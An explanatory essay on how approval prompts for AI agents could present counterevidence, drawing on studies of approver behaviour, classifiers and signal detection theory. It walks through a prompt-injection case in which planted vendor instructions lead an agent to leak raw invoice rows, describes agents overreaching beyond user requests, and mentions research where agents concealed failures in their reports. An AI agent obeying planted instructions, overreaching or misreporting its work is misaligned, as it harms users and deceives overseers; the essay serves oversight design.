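# Presenting disconfirming evidence to people who approve AI agent actions

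## What an approver decides and what the screen can show

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses tools to act on a user's behalf, for example by running commands, editing files, sending messages or spending money. Some of these actions are hard or impossible to undo, so many agents ask a person for permission before taking them. The approver is the person who allows or refuses the action, and the approval prompt is the screen that shows one proposed action and takes the approver's answer.

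Most approval prompts describe the action and ask for a yes or a no. Designers could add facts that make the action less likely to be right or permitted (disconfirming evidence, or counterevidence), an objection to it, or a plain statement that something about it is unknown. These additions are appealing because a person who sees only the case for an action has little reason to refuse it. Whether they improve decisions has to be tested, and the result depends heavily on how one counts mistakes and on what exactly the designers add.

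### One request, from proposal to execution

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent reconciling a company's supplier invoices. The user tells it to send the external auditor "summary totals only". The agent then reads a vendor's note in which an attacker has planted instructions (prompt injection). It follows them and copies raw invoice rows into report.csv, then asks to send the file to the auditor.

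The request begins as a tool call, which consists of the name of a tool (here, one that sends e-mail) and its arguments, such as the recipient and the attachment. The language model writes the call, and ordinary software around the model can carry it out or hold it back. LangChain, a company whose toolkit developers use to build agents, documents the sequence for its own product. After the model responds, a layer of software checks each tool call in the response against a policy that the developer wrote. If the policy marks the tool for review, the software saves the agent's state and pauses. The approver can then approve the call unchanged, edit its arguments, or reject it with a message that goes back to the model. A fourth answer exists for tools whose purpose is to ask the user a question. The software sends the e-mail only after the approver approves or edits the call.

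LangChain's example of an edit is changing the recipient before an e-mail goes out. In the invoice case, a rejection with the comment "totals only, please" would probably be more useful than an edit, because the agent could build a new file. The policy can also use a call's arguments to determine whether to pause, for instance pausing only when the recipient is outside the company. The other calls run without anyone seeing them, so the approver judges only some of the agent's actions.

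Developers can choose how to build the approval step. The specification of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call. It also recommends that applications show the user a tool's inputs before the call, to prevent malicious or accidental data leaks. It does not prescribe a screen design.

The request to e-mail report.csv to the auditor looks acceptable, because the user has permitted the e-mail tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. To find the fault, the approver has to know how the file was made and remember an instruction from the start of the job. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. They call a violation local if it is visible in the call itself, as with a transfer to a prohibited recipient.

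Software practitioners seem to have a similar distinction in mind. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 of them and surveyed another 115 about permission requests from agents. Their decisions depended on the scope and risk of the action, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and the environment it was running in. One of the study's recommendations is that permission systems should separate what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. In the report.csv example, the agent has permission to e-mail the auditor, but the user's instruction rules out this e-mail. An action that goes beyond what the user asked for or allowed is called overreach.

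The approver is often also the user, and has other things to do. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this double role is a large part of the difficulty. To decide well, the approver must keep track of the agent's plan, current state and earlier actions, and in their view current interfaces are not designed to support that. Someone who typed the instruction "summary totals only" an hour ago may have forgotten it.

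### Four outcomes and two rates

A proposed action is either proper or bad, where bad means harmful or forbidden, and the approver either allows it or refuses it. For the auditor request the four outcomes look like this:

| | Approver allows | Approver refuses |
| - | - | - |
| Proper action: the file holds only totals | The auditor gets the totals | The auditor waits, and the user has to sort out why |
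| Bad action: the file holds raw rows | Confidential rows leave the company for good | The rows stay inside, and the agent has to try again |

Two rates summarise how well a group of approvers performs. The unsafe approval rate is the share of bad actions they allow, and the legitimate approval rate is the share of proper actions they allow. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, participants who saw a conventional prompt with a short description judged 120 bad requests and 120 proper ones. They allowed 66 of the bad requests and 110 of the proper ones, which gives an unsafe approval rate of 55.0% and a legitimate approval rate of 91.7%.

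An interface should be judged on both the unsafe approval rate and the legitimate approval rate. A screen that frightened approvers into refusing everything would reduce unsafe approvals to zero, but it would also make the agent useless. When unsafe approvals fall, approvers may have become better at telling bad actions from good ones, or they may only have become more reluctant to say yes. Signal detection theory has separate measures for the two, sensitivity and criterion. The legitimate approval rate helps to separate these cases, because if it holds steady while unsafe approvals fall, approvers are discriminating better.

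Overall accuracy is a poor substitute because it depends on the base rate, the share of all proposed actions that are bad. Half of the requests in the experiment were bad, and participants with the conventional prompt were right 68.3% of the time. If only one request in a hundred were bad, participants who approved proper and bad requests at the same rates as before would be right about 91% of the time, and someone who approved everything without reading would be right 99% of the time. How many proper actions it is worth refusing to stop one bad one depends on the stakes. Losing an hour is much easier to justify when it prevents leaked invoices than when it prevents a badly formatted file.

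Much of the relevant evidence comes from older research on AI advice, which uses different terms, over-reliance and under-reliance. Over-reliance usually means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right, according to Raees and Papangelis's (2026) literature review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. If we treat the agent's proposal ("send this file") as advice, then allowing a bad action is over-reliance and refusing a proper one is under-reliance.

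Over-reliance measured through changes of mind, however, is not directly comparable with an unsafe approval rate, which covers every bad action. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) had people answer a question on their own before they saw the AI's answer, and counted only the cases where the two answers differed. Over-reliance was the share of the AI's wrong answers in those cases that people switched to. An approver normally has no first answer to switch from, because nobody asks whether the file should go out until the prompt appears.

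A second complication arises when another AI comments on the agent's proposal. If that AI warns against a send that should go ahead and the approver refuses it, the approver has over-relied on the commenting AI and under-relied on the agent in the same decision. A claim that a screen "reduces over-reliance" therefore means little unless we know which AI's output people were relying on.

### Five things a screen can add

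Suppose the approval prompt, with nothing added, reads "Send the invoice report to the auditor?" The additions below are of different kinds, although designers and experimenters often mix them. The wording is illustrative.

| Addition | Text for the auditor request |
| - | - |
| Exact arguments | Tool: send e-mail. Recipient: the external auditor. Attachment: report.csv. |
| Supporting explanation | The auditor needs this file to complete the reconciliation and is on your list of approved recipients. |
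| Counterargument | This file may contain more detail than the auditor should receive. |
| Disconfirming facts | The agent built report.csv from raw invoice rows. Your instruction was "summary totals only". |
| Statement of uncertainty | There is no record of which data went into report.csv. |

Showing the approver the exact arguments protects against a mismatch between the agent's description of an action and the action that will run. Hossain and colleagues take the arguments from a trusted record of events, and their design calls for a second check if the arguments change after the review. When a violation is local, such as a wrong address, the approver may need no other counterevidence because the error is visible in the arguments. In this case, the arguments contain no visible error.

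Everything in the supporting explanation is also true, but it would be just as true of a file that held only totals. An agent that has fallen for planted instructions can write it as fluently as any other agent. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) gave an early warning about this kind of text. In its experiments with human-AI teams, explanations of the AI's answers increased people's blind trust in them instead of making people more discriminating, as had been hoped.

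A counterargument is a stated reason why an action or an AI's answer may be wrong, whether or not new facts support it. The one in the table contains no new facts. Software could attach it to every e-mail with an attachment, and the approver would learn nothing about this file. It may still help by prompting the approver to open and check report.csv. Srinivasan and Thomason showed people reasons against an AI's recommendation and called them "counter-explanations".

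The screen that Hossain and colleagues designed shows the user's original restriction, word for word, at the top. Above the buttons, it states that "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and would go to the auditor. Disconfirming facts are specific to the case, so the screen could not truthfully show this statement if the file held only totals. The approver can open the recorded events behind the statement. The screen does not call the send a violation, so the approver must compare it with the restriction. All of this requires software that records each tool call and traces which files were used to make which others, and many agents run without complete records of that sort.

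A screen can show the approver that evidence is missing. The monitor behind this interface returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". It returns "unknown" when the file's history is incomplete, so missing evidence counts neither as proof that the action is allowed nor as a violation. Other systems express uncertainty as a number. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) ran a fact-checking AI 50 times on the same sentence, discarded badly formatted answers, and used the share of the remaining answers that agreed with the most common rating as its confidence. A gap in the record gives the approver something specific to check, whereas "62% confident" shows the degree of doubt but not what to check.

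The same researchers divide a screen's content differently, into search results, selected evidence, reasoning, judgments and confidence, and varied these separately across ten experiments. Separating them is useful because a counterargument that cites the raw rows is also disconfirming evidence. If approvers refuse more often after reading it, we can't tell whether the fact or the objection led them to refuse.

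The source of the text also matters. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reports that concealed failures. The Model Context Protocol requires applications to treat a tool's annotations, which describe how the tool behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. An agent's remark that it is unsure about the attachment is different evidence from a gap in an independent log, even if the two look identical on the screen.

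### Asking for objections or supplying them

All five additions give the approver text to read. A designer can instead ask the approver to think of an objection: "Before you answer, name one reason this send could be wrong." Psychologists have studied two versions of this request at length. In consider-the-opposite, people look for reasons their current judgment may be mistaken. In a premortem, they imagine that a plan has already failed and list the causes.

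Asking the approver for objections draws on information the software lacks. The approver may recall the instruction about totals, or remember that this auditor had trouble with confidential files last year. But if they never saw raw rows go into report.csv, they can't discover it by reflection. At best, the question leads them to open the file. Supplying the fact saves that work, and reading it takes less time than thinking of an objection. However, the approver then depends on whoever or whatever wrote it, and a wrong objection from the software can lead them to reject a proper action.

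Some interventions do neither. Srinivasan and Thomason also tested forced pauses, which delay the decision whether or not the person uses the time to think. Another such intervention requires people to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Experiments on these interventions provide only indirect evidence about whether counterevidence helps.

### What agent products show and which answers they accept

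Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen of them ask for approval while the agent is running. Some ask before every action by default. Others let the agent work freely inside a sandbox (a closed-off environment) and ask only when an action would reach outside it, or ask when a command matches a list of dangerous patterns.

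What the approver sees varies widely. The survey places the default prompts of Manus and ChatGPT's Actions among the least informative, since they request permission with hardly any context. Many coding agents show the raw command. Gemini CLI adds an explanation of the risk when the agent wants wider permissions, Claude Code shows proposed file edits as a comparison of old and new text, and Devin presents a whole plan for approval. According to Wang and colleagues, edits and plans get the fullest displays, while the most common request, to run a single command, usually comes with one line of command text.

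Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, shows a typical approval prompt. It contains the title "Bash command", a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command, and a line stating that the command requires approval. The approver can answer in four ways: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form; yes, and switch to a mode in which an automatic classifier reviews actions; or no. The approver can attach a comment to a plain yes or no, and the model receives a comment on a refusal as the reason for it. Three of the four answers allow the command, and two of those also reduce the number of later prompts. A saved "don't ask again" rule normally persists across sessions in the same code repository.

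Remembered answers of this kind are the most common arrangement in the survey. A few products offer more options. LangChain's toolkit lets the approver edit the call, and Cursor lets administrators allow an action, require a warning or an extra authentication step, or deny it.

The labels on these controls are not always reliable. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission, yet under "Needs approval" it created an e-mail draft without asking. Other products openly let users choose automatic review. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe a setting in OpenAI's Codex that sends decisions at the sandbox boundary to a separate agent. One reason for such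 settings is that people who see many prompts stop reading them closely.

None of the kinds of display that Wang and colleagues distinguish gives evidence against the particular action on the screen. The explanation of risk comes closest. For report.csv, it might warn that the e-mail sends a file outside the company, but that would be equally true if the agent had put only totals in the file.

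## What approvers do when prompts come often

In an example from Wang and colleagues, a developer asks Claude Code to "refactor the authentication module", and this one request can trigger dozens of prompts, one for each file write, shell command or call to an outside service. Any evidence a designer adds to the screen therefore has to work on someone who may already have answered thirty prompts that morning. What the extra evidence could improve depends on how well people handle ordinary prompts and why they make mistakes.

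### One dangerous command among routine ones

The largest experiment on this is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an article announcing that an automatic classifier would take over most approvals in the company's coding agent. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approval did no harm.

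Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, or 13.6%. The classifier judged the same commands and blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
| - | - | - |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Having a person review what the classifier let through would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

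Testers also did worse later in sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been faster clickers to begin with. Still, we would expect such a drop if attention fades. But fading attention can't explain why about 83% of testers approved a dangerous command that came early, when the session had had little time to tire them.

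The 13.6% figure may not apply directly to working developers, because the testers were in a disposable environment with no project of their own to lose, and so had little reason to read closely. But knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Developers working on their own code probably catch more, though nobody has measured how much more.

Anthropic was also arguing for its own product, and clearly dangerous commands suit a classifier that targets destructive and irreversible actions. Overreach is harder to spot, because the command may be fine in itself. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that a previous version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent.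 The same article warns that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at the same rate, they were nearly six times as likely to refuse a dangerous command early in a session, and about four and a half times as likely overall, which would mean they were paying some attention to what they approved. By the fiftieth prompt, however, they refused 5% of dangerous commands, which would be hard to distinguish from 3%.

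### Approval rates in ordinary use

That 3% comes from usage data in the same announcement, which show that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. The figure in the earlier article was 93%. Neither number proves carelessness, because a perfect approver would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the proposed commands were proper. Similarly, Mitchell and colleagues note that when people disagree with an agent less and less, the agent may have improved or the people may have stopped checking. Mitchell and colleagues suggest finding out which by planting known errors in the agent's output, and Anthropic's swapped prompt was a test of this sort.

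People treat plans differently, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of coding sessions with real users, has similar evidence. The call that takes an agent out of planning mode accounts for 0.1% of almost two million tool calls but 14.7% of the last calls before the agent stops and writes to the user. The researchers take this as a sign that users often interrupt just as the agent moves from planning to execution.

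Some of the gap probably comes from attention, but plans and commands differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't establish that people review well when the material deserves it. A plan arrives once, before any work is done, so sending it back wastes little work. It is in ordinary language and covers many choices, any of which the user might want changed. A rejection may mean "use the other library" and have nothing to do with safety. Plans may also be much more likely than commands to have something wrong with them.

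Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allowed almost anything. Anthropic also reports that 62% had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give the agent more freedom.

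### Everyday actions in plain language

Developers reading shell commands are an unusual group, but in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people without software backgrounds. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of e-mail, an airport trip and the tidying up afterwards. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for the day's stated goals and 7 were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass nobody had asked for. Every prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved.

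One group of 34 people approved or refused every action, allowing 94.1% of the necessary actions and 40.3% of the overreach. A second group of 44 saw only ten prompts, because a model had already approved eight harmless actions. Those ten included all seven overreach actions, so a prompt was far more likely to signal a problem than in the first group, but the second group still approved 46.1% of the overreach. The prompts did not explain why the model had referred these actions to a person, and without an explanation, the more selective prompts do not seem to have made people more suspicious.

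Before the day began, the remaining 35 people set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, even though no particular request was tempting them at that point. They then had to decide those cases at the approval prompt, where they approved 66.8% of the overreach.

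| Overreach action | Approved when every action had a prompt | Approved after an "ask" rule |
| - | - | - |
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 48.4% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 61.3% |
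| Read private messages | 35.3% | 73.9% |

The right-hand column leaves out people who had chosen "never" or "allow" for that kind of action, so the two columns are not directly comparable. The overall result avoids this problem because it also counts automatic blocks. The group with standing rules stopped 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that judged every action, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.1 to 32.1 points. Yan later recruited extra people for the standing-rules group alone, but the difference was similar without them. The experiment can't show why participants with standing rules were more lenient at the prompt. Perhaps writing rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk, though participants in all three groups reported high levels of control.

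Some of these approvals were arguably not mistakes. Calling the airport went beyond the task, but it was helpful, and nearly everyone allowed it. Without that action, the first group's approval rate for overreach falls from 40.3% to about 32%. A person who reads "buy a $25 lounge pass" and decides they would like one may have given permission on the spot. But participants also approved some actions that, before the task, they had said they would never want an assistant to take. An "ask" rule prompted them about such an action in 56 cases, and they approved it in 24.

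Yan's first group refused about 60% of the overreaching actions, while participants in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The people and tasks were different, so the gap has no single explanation, but two differences stand out. Yan's participants could see what each action would do without knowing any code, and they answered only 18 prompts, seven of which were bad, whereas a developer may go for days without seeing a bad one. They still spent only about eight seconds per prompt on average.

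### Three causes of careless approval

The most familiar explanation for careless approvals is habituation, in which people pay less attention to a prompt that keeps appearing. Security researchers know it from browser warnings. Salerno and colleagues asked practitioners about permissions, and 33.6% of the 107 who answered said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all alike. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who tires as prompts accumulate and found that extra prompts help up to a point and then do harm. The study had no human participants, so where that point lies for real reviewers is unknown.

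Counterevidence can reduce habituation only if it varies. If every prompt said "this command may be dangerous", approvers would soon get used to it. General awareness of risk doesn't seem to help much either. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, 64% of whom said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who reported none. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more freely.

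Paying attention does not help, however, when the prompt hides what matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. In 31 of these, the approval prompt did not reveal the effect of the action. A user who sees "python3 setup.py" cannot tell what the script will do. Similarly, "cargo build", a routine command for compiling a program, does not reveal that one of the program's components will read the user's private login key. Prompts can also make harmless actions look alarming, so an approver who refuses whatever looks alarming could refuse a harmless action. In one example, the user asked Codex to replace a word in a file, and the prompt displayed a dense shell script whose only effect was to replace that word.

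Counterevidence could help most here, because the approver lacks a fact that the screen could supply. A warning such as "This script will read your login key" would be useful to both tired and fresh approvers. The survey by Wu and colleagues offers some indirect support. Careful code reviewers were about as likely as other developers to approve actions without close review (61% against 67%, a difference that could easily be chance). But developers who inspected diffs, which show the old and new text of a file together, were less likely to do so for four types of action, including destructive commands and reading secrets. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Another possible explanation is that cautious people are more likely to inspect diffs.

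Software often can't determine what a command will do before running it. Zhong and colleagues address this with a file system that lets the agent work on provisional copies and then lists the files it changed, so that the user can discard the changes. This can undo edits and deletions but not the leak of a key, so the system asks the user before the agent reads sensitive files. According to Passi and Singh in *The Oversight Fallacy*, one reason such displays are rare is that adding a confirmation prompt is often easier than designing a usable account of what an agent has done.

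The third cause is that reading every prompt may not be worth the time. Suppose a proper check takes 30 seconds and one command in a thousand is harmful. Even if the checks never failed, the approver would spend more than eight hours on them for each harmful command stopped. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the command would have destroyed. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of being faster.

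Developers do seem to ration their attention. In the same survey, 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected requests. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at Microsoft, and found that they rarely watched agents at work. Instead, they agreed a plan beforehand and checked the result afterwards, often by looking at whether tests passed. The researchers regard these habits as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read, not as laziness. But the habits can miss harmful actions, because an agent may not follow the plan, and tests can pass even if it deleted a file elsewhere or sent one to the wrong person.

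If people sensibly weighed the effort of review against the risk, those with the most to lose should read most closely, but some of the evidence doesn't fit this. Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, told Wu and colleagues that they approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also reviewed less, and showed no sign of compensating with other safeguards. These are self-reports, but they suggest that the effort people save by skipping close review is sometimes not worth the added risk.

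Counterevidence could change the calculation if it appeared seldom and was usually right. If one in twenty of the commands that carried a specific objection were harmful, approvers making the same 30-second check would spend ten minutes per harmful command stopped, which is clearly worthwhile. If every command carried an objection, approvers would only have more to read.

None of this reaches people who have turned the prompts off. Zhong and colleagues counted user review as a contributing cause in 105 of their 290 reports, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking. Public complaints are not a fair sample of agent sessions, since people post about disasters, so the proportion may differ elsewhere. In those 80 cases, a better approval prompt could have helped only if the software had overridden the user's setting and shown it.

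## When an objection carries information

Suppose a second program, a critic, reads every action the agent proposes and can add an objection to the approval prompt. For the auditor e-mail, it might add "This file may contain more detail than the auditor should receive." The more often the critic raises this same objection to files that are fine, the less it should worry the approver.

### Odds and costs

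Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds. If 2% of proposed actions are bad, the odds that any one of them is bad are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. An objection multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the critic objects to bad actions than to good ones:

odds after the objection = likelihood ratio × odds before the objection

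If a critic is as likely to object to a good action as to a bad one, its objections have a likelihood ratio of 1. They don't change the odds that an action is bad, however persuasive they are.

The approver also has to weigh two possible mistakes. Let R be the cost of refusing a good action instead of allowing it, and M the cost of allowing a bad action instead of refusing it. If the action is bad with probability p, allowing it costs pM on average and refusing it costs (1 − p)R. Refusing is cheaper when

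p > R / (R + M)

With R = 1 and M = 20, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%, so an approver with these costs should refuse an action that has a 10% chance of being bad. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, makes the same point about credit cards. His example bank loses the whole amount of a fraudulent purchase it approves, earns 2% on a legitimate one, loses the equivalent of $20 when it annoys an honest customer by refusing a purchase, and gains $20 when it stops a fraud. The bank should then refuse a $100 purchase if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, but a $1,000 purchase if it is above about 4%. An objection of a given strength can therefore justify refusing a large payment but not a small one.

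Approvers rarely know R and M. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, address a similar problem in medicine by restating the threshold as a comparison of how bad the two possible errors are. Refusal makes sense only if allowing a bad action is at least (1 − p)/p times as harmful as refusing a good one. In their example, a patient with bacteria in her urine has a 6% chance of developing symptoms, so antibiotics are worthwhile only if failing to treat her is about 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. They doubt that it is. For the auditor request, at a risk of 2%, the question becomes "Would leaking these rows be 49 times as bad as making the auditor wait?", which an approver can at least try to answer.

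### Two critics and a thousand requests

Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are bad, with R = 1 and M = 20. Before any objection the risk is 2%, which is below the threshold, so an approver who knows nothing else should allow every request. To change that decision, an objection has to raise the odds that a request is bad from 1:49 to at least 1:20, which requires a likelihood ratio of at least 2.45.

A constant critic objects to all 1,000 requests. A selective critic objects to 80% of the bad ones (16) and 5% of the good ones (49), so its likelihood ratio is 80% / 5% = 16.

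| | Requests | Bad ones | Risk | Cheaper answer |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| Constant critic objects | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% | Allow |
| Selective critic objects | 65 | 16 | 24.6% | Refuse |
| Selective critic does not object | 935 | 4 | 0.4% | Allow |

The loss is 400 units if the approver allows every action, 980 if they refuse every action, and 129 if they follow the selective critic. Of that 129, 80 comes from the four bad actions the critic misses and 49 from the good actions it stops.

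Three out of four of the selective critic's objections are wrong, yet refusing still does less harm on average than approving. Approvers could easily dismiss the critic after a few false alarms, or hear that it catches 80% of bad actions and wrongly conclude that an action it objects to is 80% likely to be bad. Nixon and colleagues discuss a study of 553 medical practitioners who also had trouble with such estimates, widely overestimating the probability of disease both before and after a test result. Showing the correct probability on the screen would probably help, for instance "about one in four requests with this warning turn out to be bad".

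Anthropic's figures for an earlier version of its Claude Code classifier show what a real critic can achieve. A fast first stage flagged 93.4% of the overreach cases in its test set and 8.5% of ordinary actions, a likelihood ratio of about 11. After a slower second stage re-examined the flagged actions, the classifier blocked 83% of the overreach and 0.4% of ordinary actions, a ratio of about 207. If 2% of actions were overreach, an action flagged by the first stage would have an 18% chance of being overreach, and an action blocked after both stages would have an 81% chance. If only one action in a thousand were overreach, those chances would be about 1% and 17%, and a first-stage flag would no longer justify a refusal at our threshold. These ratios are rough because the test set had only 52 cases of overreach.

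An objection can also be correct and still give the approver almost no information. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), an AI critic looked for errors in worked solutions to geometry problems. It rejected all 195 solutions with wrong answers, but also 181 of the 195 with right answers, a likelihood ratio of about 1.08. Human reviewers checked eight of its rejections of right-answer solutions and agreed with all of them, so the critic was apparently finding real flaws in the reasoning, but those flaws were nearly as common when the answer was right. Similarly, the objection "this command deletes files" doesn't help an approver identify a bad clean-up command, because it is also true of every proper one.

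### Refusing more without judging better

So far the approver has known only the base rate and the critic's record. Real approvers also look at the request, and some judge it better than others. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people overseeing AI. In this theory, each request looks more or less suspicious to the approver. Bad requests look more suspicious on average than good ones, but the two groups overlap, and the approver refuses any request that looks more suspicious than some cut-off.

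Let H be the share of bad actions refused and F the share of good actions refused. H is then 1 minus the unsafe approval rate, and F is 1 minus the legitimate approval rate. Sensitivity and criterion are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(50%) = 0 and z(90%) = 1.28. Sensitivity, d′, is how far apart bad and good requests look to the approver. The criterion, c, is where the cut-off lies relative to the midpoint between them, and a lower c means that the approver refuses more readily. The sign depends on what one counts as a hit. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which studies when language models choose to act, counts acting when one should, so there a higher c means more caution.

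Here are three invented screens, each used for the same 1,000 requests:

| | Bad refused (H) | Good refused (F) | d′ | c | Cost |
| - | - | - | - | - | - |
| Plain prompt | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 0.64 | 298 |
| Screen that adds caution | 74% | 26% | 1.29 | 0.00 | 359 |
| Screen that improves judgment | 74% | 10% | 1.92 | 0.32 | 202 |

Both new screens cut the unsafe approval rate from 50% to 26%, but approvers using the cautious one can't tell bad actions from good any better than before. That screen stops about five more bad actions by refusing 157 more good ones, and ends up costing more than the plain prompt. Reporting only the unsafe approval rate would make both screens look successful.

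More caution is sometimes the right response. If 10% of the requests were bad instead of 2%, the cautious screen would cost 754 units and the plain prompt 1,090. As *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains, the best cut-off depends on the base rate, the costs and the sensitivity. With the symbols used here and a base rate b, it is

best c = ln[(1 − b)R / (bM)] / d′

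For approvers with a d′ of 1.28, this gives a best criterion of 0.70 when 2% of requests are bad and −0.62 when 10% are. Approvers with the plain prompt had a criterion of 0.64, which was already close to the best for a 2% base rate, so at that rate the extra caution could only make their decisions worse.

Experiments have found shifts in the criterion without a clear change in sensitivity. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation with or without further help, and some could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation. Accuracy and sensitivity (d′) did not differ significantly between the groups. But all three groups that saw a recommendation needed less evidence to report a theme, and their criterion (c) was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people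 working alone. Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d′ but not a different c. Each person judged only 20 sets, ten of them in training, so the study could have missed small differences in sensitivity.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a larger shift in *Beyond Accuracy*, though their reviewers were five language models, not people. The models judged an assistant's restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's requirements. The customer review that exposed the fault was always shown, but the researchers varied how thoroughly the assistant claimed to have checked its choice. When the assistant gave no account of its checks, the models wrongly rejected 39% of the sound recommendations. When it gave a detailed account, they wrongly rejected 60%, even though the account supported the recommendation. They caught at least 99% of the faulty ones in both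 conditions. Sensitivity changed little, from 2.42 to 2.66, while the criterion c fell from −0.94 to −1.59.

Chen and colleagues calculate that the detailed account would be worthwhile only if missing a fault were about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. That assumes half the recommendations are faulty. If 2% were, the same change in error rates would be worthwhile only if a miss were more than 700 times as bad. In about 60% of the wrongful rejections, the models' stated reason was that it was unclear which restaurant a customer review described. Labelling each review with its restaurant removed that complaint and cut the wrongful rejections, though the more suspicious models still rejected more sound recommendations as the account grew more detailed. This suggests that when an approval prompt warns about raw rows, it should name the file that contains them.

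### Can a constant objection prompt thought?

One could reply that an objection may be meant to make the approver look elsewhere. A vague remark about the auditor's file has a likelihood ratio of 1 if it appears on every request, but an approver who opens report.csv because of it will find the raw rows, which are very strong evidence.

This is a good reply, and comparing the losses can support it. Suppose that refusing a good action wastes five minutes, which we count as one unit, and that a 30-second check always reveals whether an action is bad. Checking all 1,000 requests then takes 100 units and catches every bad action. Checking only the 65 requests that the selective critic objects to takes 6.5 units, and the four bad actions it misses add 80, for a total of 86.5. The two approaches are therefore close, and the constant reminder would be better if each missed bad action meant a loss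 of more than about 23 units.

The weak point is the assumption that people will make all 1,000 checks when 98% of them find nothing. Anthropic's testers were less likely to refuse a dangerous command after many prompts, so approvers seem unlikely to keep opening files in response to a sentence they have already read hundreds of times.

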